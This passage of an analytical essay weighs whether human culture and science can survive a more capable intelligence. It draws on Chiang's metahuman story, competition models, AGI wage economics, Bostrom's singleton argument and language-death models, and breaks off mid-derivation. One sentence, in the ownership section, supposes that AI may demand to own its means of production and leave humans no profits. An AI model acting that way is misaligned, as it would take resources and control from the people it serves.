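# Whether human culture and science can survive alongside a more capable intelligence

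## The argument that human culture will survive a superior intelligence

People have never shared the world with an intelligence that does science better than they do. If one appeared, whether a machine or an altered human, human culture might carry on, survive only as a relic, be absorbed into the newcomer's culture or vanish. Culture here means the knowledge, skills, norms, language and works that people learn from one another and pass on. Science is an awkward part of it because scientists prize being first to discover something, and a more capable intelligence would usually do so before them.

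By 2026, working mathematicians had taken up a question that had long belonged to philosophy and science fiction. *Mathematics and AI* (2026), an essay on the website of Oxford's computer science department, has a postscript dated 7 October about a collection of manuscripts in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claims to have solved 372 major problems. According to the postscript, the human infrastructure for understanding mathematical truth is in danger, though the truth itself is not.

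The best-known argument that human culture would survive comes from a one-page story by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. "Catching crumbs from the table" appeared in *Nature* on 1 June 2000 and is written as an editorial from a future scientific journal. Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" when he collected it in 2002, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The unnamed editor asks what role human scientists have once research has moved beyond human comprehension, and argues that they still have work to do.

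### Metahumans and the end of original research

The superior intelligence in the story is descended from humans. Doctors can perform the "Sugimoto gene therapy" on an embryo before its nerve cells begin to form, and the child becomes a "metahuman", with a brain that can use digital neural transfer (DNT), a medium for sharing findings without human language. As metahumans came to dominate experimental research, they released more and more of their results through DNT alone, and human journals were left with second-hand translations.

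The gap then widened on its own. Without DNT, people could not fully understand the earlier discoveries or properly use the new research tools, while metahumans kept improving DNT and relied on it more. The journals were reduced to publishing popularisations, and poor ones, because the translations puzzled even the most brilliant human readers. By the time the editor writes, no one has submitted a report of original research for twenty-five years.

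Some scientists left the field. Those who stayed took up what the editor calls hermeneutics, the interpretation of difficult texts. They study metahuman publications, devices and research sites. They have had successes. Experiments have confirmed the "Humphries decipherment" of ten-year-old metahuman papers on histocompatibility genetics, which concerns whether one body will accept another's tissue. They have had less success with a metahuman collider under the Gobi Desert. They cannot agree on how to explain the pattern of neutrinos it gives off, and the portable detector they use to observe it is itself a metahuman device whose workings they do not understand.

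### The editor's premises

Critics in the story call all this a waste of time. They compare it to a Native American research effort into smelting bronze when steel tools from Europe are there for the taking. The editor's answer to them, together with the rest of the editorial, makes an argument with six premises, though the fourth is really a conclusion from the three before it:

1. Humans and metahumans do not compete, because the economy supplies goods in abundance.
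2. Humans cannot be assimilated, because the gene therapy works only on embryos and parents have almost stopped choosing it. (Assimilation is the loss of a culture because its members or their children adopt another one, although the people themselves survive.)
3. Humans are in no danger of extinction.
4. Human culture will therefore probably survive well into the future.
5. The scientific tradition is a vital part of that culture.
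6. Interpretation is a legitimate method of science and adds to human knowledge just as original research did.

The editor argues that the bronze comparison fails because humans and metahumans are not competitors. Unlike most low-technology cultures that met a high-technology one, humans in the story are not at risk of assimilation or extinction.

This is a strange reply because it addresses safety, when the critics' complaint was about usefulness. Even if the Native American smelters had lived in perfect security, with no settlers nearby, their research would still have produced a metal inferior to the one they could already get. To answer the critics, the editor needs premise 6, and could have given a better argument for it. In the terms of the critics' comparison, the human scientists in the story are taking the steel apart to see how it was made, rather than working on bronze. That is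 a sensible thing for a metallurgist to do on meeting a better metal. The comparison would fit someone who continued the old research by the old methods and ignored what metahumans had found, but the editorial mentions nobody like that.

### How much weight the premises bear

On the first premise, Chiang has the editor claim only that there is "no evidence of such competition" in "today's economy". Competition could still exist undetected or arise later. The absence of evidence would count for more if the people who looked for it could understand what metahumans were doing. An abundance of goods also doesn't include things that no economy can multiply, such as land or the working lives of gifted young people.

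The second premise combines two claims of very different strength. In the story, adults are biologically unable to become metahumans, but their children can. The therapy therefore allows assimilation over a generation, and parents avoid it because they dislike the result. A couple with a metahuman child must either allow the child DNT and watch him or her grow incomprehensible to them, or withhold it, which the editor likens to the deprivation of Kaspar Hauser, the youth who turned up in Nuremberg in 1828 and claimed to have grown up alone in a dark cell. Hardly any parents now accept that choice, but the share who choose the therapy has dropped "almost to zero in recent years", so it was once higher, and nothing in the editorial rules out its rising again.

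Linguists have studied how parents make such choices. Lewis and Simons (2010), in *Assessing Endangerment*, describe how a language first loses uses, as people stop expecting to hear it at work or in school. Parents then judge another language more valuable for their children, and the first one loses its speakers as well. Human science in the story has already lost its chief use. The parallel is imperfect, because parents in the story are deterred by the fear that their child will become unintelligible to the whole family, which does not usually happen to a child who grows up in another language. If that fear faded, or if the disadvantages of an ordinary mind grew, premise 2 would have little support.

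The argument would be weaker still if the editorial's main example of something worth discovering, a therapy that would let individuals gradually upgrade their minds to the metahuman level, became real. The editor argues that metahumans might never think of exploring such a therapy, and that this possibility alone justifies continued human research. But the editor considers human culture safe because people already born have no way to assimilate, and the therapy would give them one. People who changed slowly might bring their culture with them, but the editorial doesn't make that argument.

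Premise 3 has no support of its own. If humans and metahumans do not compete, they will not struggle over resources, but accidents and side effects could still cause human extinction. Scientists who cannot explain a collider's emissions are poorly placed to judge whether it is safe. The editor believes that metahumans tend to be unaware of human concerns, and offers this as a reason why human researchers might notice applications that metahumans miss. But the same unawareness would be alarming if metahumans ran large experiments near humans.

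Even if all three of these premises hold, the fourth does not quite follow. Chiang's editor considers only losses that come from outside, but a tradition can end without rivals, converts or deaths. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of July 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers first imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but no one would know what to do with it, and he thinks a revival would take decades. He then imagines that nobody dies, but AI has become so good at mathematics that people no longer put in the years of effort it takes to become an expert. After a decade or two, the literature has grown enormously, in some form, but no human community understands it. The tradition is gone in this second case even if goods are abundant and nobody has joined another culture.

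Premise 5 is ambiguous because "vital" can mean that a culture would die without its science or only that science is an important part of it. On the first meaning, the survival of culture guarantees the survival of science, but nobody can establish that culture will survive without first showing that science will, and premises 1 to 3 do not show that. Culture could survive while science lapsed on the second meaning, since most human beings have lived in cultures without journals or laboratories.

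*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), which discusses the story, agrees with the editor and goes further. It defines science as the art of explaining nature to humans, holds that there is no science beyond human language, and attributes the fear of losing science to forgetting that it is a playful pursuit of curiosity. By this definition, whatever metahumans exchange through DNT is not science, and no one can overtake human scientists at their own activity. This use of the word is coherent, but it saves science only by definition and leaves open whether anyone would still fund the activity or want to be trained in it.

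Premise 6 has the best support from actual practice. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), written by a theoretical physicist, describes work on scattering amplitudes, the formulas that give the probabilities of the different ways in which subatomic particles can collide. Physicists can already calculate these with Feynman's diagrams, but the method is inefficient. So the physicist does the calculation with the diagrams, looks for patterns in the resulting formula, and tries to turn each pattern into a shortcut. The diagrams in some sense already contain every such pattern, much as the story's metahumans already know whatever its human scientists can discover, but people still have to find a pattern before they can use it. This is good evidence that extracting an answer that already exists can be real research. It is weaker evidence that human scientists could do the same with metahuman work,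 because physicists invented Feynman's diagrams and understand them.

Human scientists in the story have a role as interpreters partly because metahumans explain themselves so badly. Gowers raises the possibility that a more capable intelligence would explain itself well. Language models are already often good at explaining mathematical ideas, and he asks why a later one could not write the ideal textbook for each reader. Human interpretation would then still add to human knowledge, but it would no longer be needed to do so, and the editor's defence of it depends on its usefulness.

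### An editor with a journal to fill

The speaker here is a fictional editor, not Chiang himself. The editor runs a journal for human readers that has not received a piece of original research in 25 years, and if interpretation is not science, the journal has nothing to publish. The editor could still be right, but this interest helps explain why the editorial is so brisk about extinction and ends on a consolation. It reminds subscribers that the technologies that made metahumans possible were the work of humans who "were no smarter than we". That is true in the story, but it has no bearing on whether humans can contribute anything now.

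It is hard to say how seriously Chiang takes the argument. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, reports that he explains in his notes to the 2002 collection that he wrote the piece for a *Nature* project in which writers imagined possible outcomes of current research. In the same notes, he points out that some people alive today know of the computer revolution, if at all, only as something that happens to other people elsewhere. His story puts the readers of *Nature* in that position. This suggests a good deal of irony at the editor's expense, but it does not affect the strength of the premises.

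In *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, the literary scholars Herche and Kern (2025) give a postcolonial reading of the story as one about power, which narrates "a constant state of being overpowered". They connect it with Walter Mignolo, a theorist of decolonisation who describes the worldwide spread of Western ways of knowing as a colonial imposition and asks who constructs knowledge, when and why. They discuss the story only in their opening pages, before turning to two of Chiang's other works, and do not examine the editor's reasoning.

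Their question still exposes a gap in the editor's argument. The editor's premises about safety concern goods, embryos and lives, but not control over knowledge, which metahumans have in the story. They decided to publish through a medium that other people's brains could not use, and this ended human research without conquest and in the midst of plenty. The colonial parallel is only partial, because colonial powers imposed their schools and languages on other peoples, whereas Chiang's metahumans impose nothing and have simply stopped writing for human readers. A scientist shut out in this way may feel just as overpowered, but the remedy would be access to metahuman work, whereas a colonised people might want freedom from the coloniser's schools and languages.

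### Five grades of survival

The editor concludes that human culture will "survive", which can mean several things. After Gowers's pandemic, mathematics survives in a library but is no longer a living practice, meaning an activity that still recruits and trains newcomers and can change by its own standards. Even a fully living practice may depend on institutions that somebody else controls. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, school, journal or university, that organises what people do together. It helps to separate five grades of survival.

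| Grade | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded | Texts, objects or instructions that nobody practises from | The mathematical literature after every mathematician has died |
| 2. Performed for display | People who enact the practice for an audience or as a sign of identity | A blacksmith who forges horseshoes for visitors to an open-air museum |
| 3. Living | Practitioners who train newcomers and can change the practice by its own standards | A craft whose apprentices become masters and alter its designs |
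| 4. Self-governing | Practitioners whose own institutions settle aims, membership and rules, and control the means | A university that appoints its professors, sets its courses and manages its own funds |
| 5. Influential over the wider world | A self-governing practice whose results or norms shape what outsiders do | Medical research whose findings change what doctors in every country prescribe |

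Linguists already grade the survival of languages in this way. Lewis and Simons built a thirteen-level scale, from international use down to extinction, because the existing schemes were too coarse. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, used the single label "safe" for everything from a world language to one that thrives only within its own community. The bottom of the scale needed finer divisions too. *Ethnologue*, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, used to list a language with no speakers as extinct. After members of the ethnic groups concerned wrote in to object, it added the category "dormant" for a language that nobody speaks but that still marks a people's identity. The distinction between extinct and dormant is close to the one between the first two grades in the table. A language's place in the lower levels of the scale depends mostly on whether parents pass it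 on at home, and institutions outside the home matter more towards the top. Something similar should hold for a science, with training students in place of teaching children at home.

UNESCO's *What is intangible cultural heritage* (2011) describes living heritage as constantly changing, with each generation adding to it. This helps the editor's case, since the move from original research to interpretation could be a change of this kind rather than the death of science, even if the scientists had little choice about it.

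For science, the editorial's argument supports at most the third grade in the table, and only assuming that young people keep joining. Premises 1 to 3, if true, mean that nobody will destroy human culture, but a culture that nobody destroys can still survive only in museums. Only premise 6 raises science to the third grade, because the interpreters dispute findings and test them by experiment, which shows that they have working standards. The editorial doesn't show that they have students. It mentions scientists who left and scientists who stayed, but none who joined, and after twenty-five years even the youngest people who wrote the last original papers would be around fifty.

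The fourth grade is out of reach. Human scientists in the story choose their own topics and keep their own journal, but they depend on metahumans for their texts and at least one of their instruments, and they have no say over what metahumans release. The editor never mentions who controls the courts and governments or who owns that abundant economy. Influence over the wider world appears only as a hope, in the imagined therapy, and there is no sign that any metahuman reads human research. Other parts of human culture might do better than science. People could go on running their own churches and football leagues with no metahuman taking an interest, but the editor makes no argument about those.

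The premises need different kinds of evidence. Evidence for premise 1 can come from ecology and the economics of trade, which both study when a stronger competitor leaves room for a weaker one. Premise 2 depends on why people give up their own culture for a stronger one. Premise 3 matters less if a successor, meaning a being that takes humanity's place, could carry on human culture. Premise 4 can be checked against the history of traditions that others have surpassed. Premise 5 depends on what keeps a scientific tradition alive and why anyone should want to keep it, and premise 6 on how much people can understand of work they could not have done themselves. Weaker cultures that kept their institutions show what it takes to reach the fourth grade.

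## When a stronger competitor leaves room for a weaker one

Chiang's editor claims that humans and metahumans do not compete and that humans are in no danger of extinction, but offers little support for either claim beyond the phrase "economy of abundance". Ecologists and economists have both studied what happens when one party is better than another at getting or making what both want. Ecologists have found that the weaker party often dies out, whereas in the economics of trade it always has something to gain, though perhaps not enough to live on.

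### Competitive exclusion

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Gause tested competition between two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that lives in water. Each species did well alone. When he grew them together, *P. aurelia* continued to thrive and *P. caudatum* died out, according to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource*. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the disappearance of one population because another uses the same limiting resource more effectively.

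A species can win a competition without being stronger overall. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* had more resistance to the waste that builds up in a crowded culture. Which has the advantage depends on whether food or waste is the deciding factor. In Birch's experiments with grain beetles, which teaching slides from Weber State University describe, one species died out at about 29 degrees and the other at about 32. So a more intelligent newcomer won't necessarily displace people. The outcome depends on what runs short and who copes better with the shortage. But a superior intelligence, unlike a beetle, could probably change the conditions it competes under.

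Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately in the 1920s, wrote down equations for such contests. For the weaker population, here population 1, the equation is:

dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − (N1 + a12·N2)/K1)

N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations, and r1 is the rate at which population 1 grows when it has plenty of room. K1 is the largest size at which the environment can support population 1 without population 2. a12 measures how much of population 1's room one member of population 2 takes up. If a12 is 0.2, five members of population 2 crowd population 1 as much as one extra member of its own would. Population 2, the stronger one, has an equation of the same form, with K2 and a21.

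The two populations can coexist if each would still grow from a handful of survivors while the other was at its full size. The weaker population can do this if a12·K2 is smaller than K1, and the stronger one can if a21·K1 is smaller than K2. If neither could recover from a handful, the one that starts far enough ahead drives the other to extinction.

Suppose K1 is 100, K2 is 1,000 and a21 is 0.5. If a12 is 0.05, the stronger population at full size takes up 50 of the weaker one's 100 places, so the weaker one can survive. Setting both growth rates to zero gives its equilibrium size, N1 = (K1 − a12·K2)/(1 − a12·a21) = 50/0.975, or about 51. If a12 is 0.2, the stronger population at full size takes up the equivalent of 200 places, more than the 100 available, and the weaker one dies out. The table adds two cases in which the environment becomes richer.

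| K1 | K2 | a12 | Weaker population settles at | Stronger population settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 51 | 974 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 0.05 | 154 | 2,923 |

The third row should worry Chiang's editor, because the weaker population is crowded out even though the environment supports far more life in total than before. Individual competitors take no more than they did, since a12 is still 0.05, but all of the growth went to the stronger population, and its numbers crowded out the weaker one. In the fourth row, which is also a case of abundance, both populations share in the growth and the weaker one triples.

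The model leaves out most of what people would rely on in this position. Its populations affect each other only by using up resources, whereas trade can increase the population each side can support. Property rights would reserve some places for the weaker population however inefficiently it used them, and a law could limit K2. The model also measures only population size, which is a poor measure of a culture. Fifty-one people may keep a craft alive if they train apprentices, though even a hundred will lose it without doing so.

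### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give five haircuts in an hour, while a person can write one report or give one haircut. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 20 reports for each haircut, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in haircuts. A producer has this advantage in a good when it gives up less than others to produce it, even if they are better at producing everything. If the person trades one haircut for ten reports, the person gets ten reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine's owner gets a haircut for ten reports instead of 20.

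This argument shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that the person will earn enough to live on. Matthew Barnett made this point in January 2025 in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, responding to commentators who treat comparative advantage as a guarantee of decent jobs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett says that anyone can "create" a job by accepting a low enough wage, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the wage will cover the price of food.

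If anyone can rent the machine for $1 an hour and it gives five haircuts in that time, each haircut costs 20 cents. A barber who gives one haircut an hour cannot charge more than that for long, because customers would go to the machine. In general, the hourly wage for a task cannot stay above the machine's hourly cost divided by how many times faster it works than the person. In the example, reports now cost a cent each, so the barber can buy 20 with an hour's pay, when she could have written only one in that time. She gains a great deal from trade, but a ten-hour day still leaves her with only two dollars for food and rent.

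*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay that relies on comparative advantage, argues that highly skilled people don't take every job because they can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, and that AGI will face similar limits. A commenter on the essay objects that any company that refuses to use robots at a twentieth of the cost of humans will go out of business. By the same arithmetic, both could be right if people stayed employed at a twentieth of their former pay.

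Even the gains from trade depend on trade being easy to arrange. The machine needs twelve minutes for a haircut, so if it also needs twelve minutes to explain to a person what the customer wants, hiring the person saves no time. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin recall the common comparison of humans facing AGI to ants facing humans, and the argument that useful exchange is possible even with something small and weak. People don't trade with ants, surely in large part because nobody can communicate an offer to an ant. Chiang's metahumans publish in a medium that people cannot use, which suggests that explaining a job to a human might take them more effort than doing it themselves.

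### Limits on the supply of machines

The ceiling on a person's pay rises with the machine's rent, which might be very high. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2026 repost from Noah Smith's economics blog, Noahpinion, gives an example. In an hour, a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value if the AI works as a doctor and $2,000 if it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, just as the machine was five times faster at haircuts, but using it as a doctor for an hour means giving up $2,000 of engineering. So the human doctor still treats the patient and can earn up to $200. The doctor can earn more than the barber's 20 cents entirely because machines are scarce.

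Noahpinion argues that all of this will still matter however abundant and cheap computing becomes, because a richer society has more to spend, and its spending raises the value of AI's best uses "without limit". This is true if something keeps computing scarce relative to demand, but the post doesn't show that anything would.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives reason to doubt it. The paper models an economy in which computers can do all useful work with a finite amount of computing, and in which the supply of computing grows without bound. In this model, the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant, A. The wage for any skill then settles at or below A times the amount of computing needed to replicate the hardest task that the skill covers. The ceiling on the barber's wage therefore applies to every occupation.

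Restrepo also explains why people cannot keep some essential job for themselves, although the economist Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage might lead a reader to expect that they could. He calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its price rises without limit. If people did all of one kind of bottleneck work and machines did everything else, the machines' output would keep growing while the human part stayed fixed, until it became profitable to use machines for the human part as well. Other work is "supplementary", and machines may never take it over, because so many people are available to do it that automating it isn't worth the computing power.

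He suggests that arts and crafts, literature and hospitality may prove supplementary, but he lists advancing science among the likely bottlenecks, along with feeding people and producing energy. On this view, a novelist is more likely than a chemist to work in a field that machines leave alone. Machines would take over chemistry because the economy needs it, whereas the editor treats the field's importance as a reason for it to survive. Chemists could still work beside the machines and earn the value of the computing they saved.

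Workers' share of total income falls to zero in Restrepo's model. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even at the higher figure, eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of all computing. He puts current computing capacity at only 10^21, equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains on the same estimates, so a limited supply of machines could protect wages for some time.

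Workers need not become poor even if their share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without it and produce what they used to produce. If they would earn more there, the economy has not been using them efficiently. In a version of the model where machines also do research, the equation for output implies that real wages keep rising with technology, even as labour's share disappears. Noahpinion's optimism about pay could therefore be right, but for a different reason. Restrepo notes, however, that the argument about the zone fails if production depends on other finite resources, since people in the zone would have to compete for them. A culture that wanted to withdraw to such a zone would face the same problem, because it would need land.

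In other recent models, the result depends on which tasks are hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates thinking from physical work, which is harder to automate. In its worked example, labour's share of income stays at about one half after machines take over the thinking, then falls to zero by year 100 as they take over physical work too. If machines never master physical work, or if computing stops growing, the share stays above zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines what happens as the last tasks that need people disappear. Better tools make people more productive in the tasks that remain, and labour income can avoid collapse if the tools improve fast enough to offset the loss of tasks.

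The record so far is less alarming. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and more automation would lower it further while raising average wages, though wages in some sectors could fall. But in the paper's model, wages peak at a certain labour share and should fall as the share drops below it, so this wage gain doesn't carry over to an economy that needs almost no workers.

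Even if comparative advantage kept people in work, they might have to change occupations. Noahpinion describes a scenario in which AI takes over doctors' work, but ten years later humans are needed as doctors again because computing power has more valuable uses. By then the medical schools would have declined, and without teachers the profession could not be rebuilt as quickly as a market can reassign machines.

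### Income from ownership and from human-made goods

People who own enough machines don't need high wages, but many people own few assets or none. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, argues that once capital can fully replace labour, capital's share of income will rise to 100%, and nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. When poorer households do own something, it is often a house, which is of little use in making robots or energy.

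Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution. Trammell suggests that it might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. He and Patel conclude that a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the vanishing labour share and the tax. He objects that their essay conflates several separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up bearing a tax.

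Restrepo proposes treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. That would directly address the problem of the barber's two dollars. But people would depend on whoever enforced their claims, and enforcement could weaken through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to need human participation less. Noahpinion adds that AI may one day demand to own its means of production, and then none of the profits would go to humans.

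The wage ceiling also depends on customers not caring who does the work, but for some goods they do care. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship, and people still watch humans play chess. A machine can't undercut humans on such goods, because its version is a different good. Restrepo is sceptical about how far this extends, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a far better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. Parents surely wouldn't, but diagnosis is an unusually poor example of a good that people want from humans. Friendship is a better example, since few people would want a more capable stranger to replace a friend.

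*On comparative advantage and AGI* raises another objection, using horses as an example. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Human performers and companions might likewise find some work, but not enough for everyone who wants it, or not at a high enough wage.

If only humans want human-made goods, selling them can't sustain a culture without income from ownership or public support. People in a town could sell one another concerts and portraits indefinitely, but they would still need food and energy. If the machine economy controlled the supply of both and had no demand for portraits, the town would need its own land, income from shares, or public support to obtain them.

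Science fits this market poorly. Patients who want a cure don't care who discovered it, and governments justify most of their research funding by results of that kind. People might still pay to read or hear how another human worked something out. That would support some science, but probably much less than now and with more emphasis on good stories.

### Bostrom's argument that flourishing is a handicap

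The worries so far have been about people who cannot earn enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raises a different one, about the things people do when they aren't trying to earn or reproduce. Art, play, love and curiosity take time and resources. Agents that put everything into acquiring resources and copying themselves will tend to grow faster than agents that put some of their time and resources into these activities. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves quickly, so this selection could happen faster than biological reproduction allows.

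In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, agents hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules for efficiency, until no conscious mind is left. In the other, agents may still be conscious, but they spend their lives on constant, repetitive work because nothing else is profitable. He presents both as possibilities rather than predictions. He uses them to challenge the assumption that evolution will keep favouring things like jokes and music because it produced beings who make them.

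Evolution may have favoured dancing and storytelling for a reason that could disappear. A person who dances well or tells a good story shows health and intelligence that are hard to fake, which attracts mates and allies. Bostrom suggests that future agents might find ways of proving their qualities that take less effort. If they could inspect one another's abilities directly, dancing would use up time and energy without giving them any advantage.

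Voluntary restraint would not solve this. A person or country that protected art at the expense of growth would fall behind those that did not, so the protection would have to cover everyone. Bostrom concludes that in such conditions only a "singleton" could prevent the loss. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. It could tax agents who cared only for growth and subsidise those who lived more fully, which would change which kinds of agent prospered. It would have to be established before the other agents grew strong enough to resist it. Trammell and Patel make a similar case for a global tax, because capital would leave a country that taxed it when others did not.

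I think the argument's weakest point is the word "lose".

A competitor that grows more slowly need not disappear. Suppose that one agent reinvests everything and grows its wealth at 5% a year, while another spends something on music and grows its wealth at 4%. If they start out equal, after 500 years the music lover holds less than 1% of their combined wealth but is more than 300 million times richer than at the start. The small share matters little for goods that an economy can produce more of. The music lover does lose out if the two are bidding for a fixed stock of land, where only the share matters, or if the richer agent can take what the other has.

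Another objection is that agents who plan ahead can postpone acting on their tastes. An agent that loved music could reinvest everything for a thousand years, match its rival's growth, and enjoy the music afterwards. This works for an immortal agent with fixed preferences, but a human musical tradition would not survive the wait, because it needs players to teach other players.

Curiosity may also be less of a handicap than Bostrom's examples suggest, since undirected inquiry sometimes leads to useful discoveries, and an agent that never did any might fall behind. But a competitive world would then preserve curiosity only as far as it gave an advantage, and the curious agents might not be human. The proposed solution is also dangerous, because a power strong enough to protect every culture on Earth could suppress any of them, and nobody could leave its territory.

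### What abundance cannot multiply

Abundance removes some kinds of competition. People with enough food do not fight over it, and Chiang's editor would be right if machines made everything that humans and metahumans wanted, using resources that neither would miss. But machines and people both need land and energy.

Epoch AI's long-run argument depends on this. It models output as A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is technology, L is labour (including that of machines), K is equipment, W is land, and the exponents add up to one. If labour and equipment both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−c). With c at 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the wage falls by half. Barnett expects better technology to offset this fall for many years, perhaps long after AGI arrives, but not for ever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about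 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with physics.

When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people would die and labour would become scarce again. Machines remove that floor if they can do the work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Ecologists have a similar rule that when species compete for a single resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are one person's guesses, and people with other income could survive such a fall.

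Noahpinion is optimistic about jobs but accepts the danger to land and energy. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things when cars arrived, but city land and human care had more profitable uses, and most of the horses disappeared. The post also gives human examples. Farms growing for distant markets use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave local households short, and historians think cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. The post therefore favours limits on the land and energy that data centres can use, which would be a limit on K2 in the Lotka-Volterra example. It also argues that chip factories have become so expensive that chips may run short well before energy does, which would give governments time.

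Premise 3 is therefore not secure, but competition would lead to extinction only after several steps. Machines would have to bid up or seize what people need to live, people would have to lack property and public support, and governments would have to fail to intervene or lose the power to do so. A superior intelligence could bring all this about without hostility, just as the motor industry displaced horses. Horses survived because people liked having some around, but if humans survived only because machines liked having some around, human culture would be closer to a museum than to a living culture.

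Attention is limited in a different way, because a person has only 24 hours in a day however rich the economy becomes. Abundance increases the competition for those hours by giving people more ways to fill them. A superior intelligence that made better films, games and conversation would compete with human artists for audiences, even if it wanted nothing from people. It would also compete with teachers for the years that a gifted student might spend learning physics. Abundance would help in that people who didn't have to earn a living could spend ten years on a difficult subject, though they might not want to.

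Status cannot be abundant. If everyone receives a prize, it no longer distinguishes anyone, and only one person or group can be first to prove a theorem. Human scientists could award status among themselves, as runners do even though cars are faster. But science currently gives priority to whoever makes a discovery first, and the humans in Chiang's story have already lost that contest. The editor reports the loss in the opening sentence, as 25 years without any original research, but then finds no evidence of competition.

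## When people leave their own culture for a stronger one

A culture can have all the land and energy it needs and still end because its members' children prefer another one. Chiang's editor is sure this won't happen to humans, but the outcome depends on parents continuing to refuse the gene therapy. Real people have faced similar choices.

### Paying in instalments

In Chiang's story, hardly any parents will give up their child's company so that the child can have a better mind, which the editor finds "not surprising." They must decide before the birth and can't change their minds later, and a permanent loss like that deters people even when the benefit is large.

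Parents who would refuse the full upgrade for their child might accept it in small steps. Suppose a couple value the full upgrade at 60. The pain of a gap between parents and child rises with the square of the gap, reaching 100 for a full metahuman, because parents can still enjoy the company of a slightly cleverer child. The couple refuse the full upgrade, since 60 is less than 100. If doctors could offer a tenth of it to each generation, the benefit would be 6 and the pain only 1, so every couple would accept. After ten generations their descendants would be full metahumans and no couple would have lost a child, but the first couple would find the last child as incomprehensible as one who had received the full upgrade at once.

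The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how the pain grows. If it grew in proportion to the gap, a tenth of the upgrade would cause a pain of 10, and parents would refuse that too. But small differences between parents and children usually do little harm, so it is more natural to assume that the pain grows with the square of the gap.

The therapy for adults that the editor hopes for would also work gradually. Parents who could upgrade themselves would no longer lose a metahuman child, which would remove the main reason for refusing the embryo therapy. The editor calls the new therapy a bridge across a cultural divide but doesn't consider whether most people would use it to leave human culture.

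Some people might upgrade only halfway. A half-upgraded scientist who could follow metahuman work and still talk to ordinary colleagues would be the best interpreter the editor's journal could have. Researchers who study competition between languages have examined the same question of whether people in the middle form a lasting group or only a stage in the transition.

### The Abrams-Strogatz model of language death

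Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, treated languages as competitors for speakers. Two languages, X and Y, share a population in which everybody speaks exactly one of them. If x is the fraction who speak X, then:

dx/dt = (1 − x)·c·x^a·s − x·c·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)

The first term is the flow of people from Y to X. The share of people who speak Y, and so could switch, is 1 − x. Each is more likely to switch the more people speak X and the higher its status, s, which measures the social and economic opportunities X offers compared with Y on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is the flow from X to Y, which depends in the same way on how many people speak Y and on Y's status, 1 − s. The constant c sets the overall rate of switching, and the exponent a sets how strongly that rate depends on how many people already speak the other language.

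Abrams and Strogatz fitted these terms to the number of speakers of endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. For part of the history of Quechua, the most widely spoken indigenous language of the Americas, they used the share of Catholic masses offered in it. To their surprise, the exponent was roughly the same across cultures, averaging 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

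One language wins because the exponent a is above 1. If a were exactly 1, the numbers of speakers would cancel out and the language with the higher status would always take over. Above 1, a large language attracts more than its proportional share of switchers, so any lead tends to grow. The flows balance at a point between the two extremes, but a slight shift either way ends with everybody speaking the same language.

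The balance point can be worked out by setting the two flows equal, which gives:

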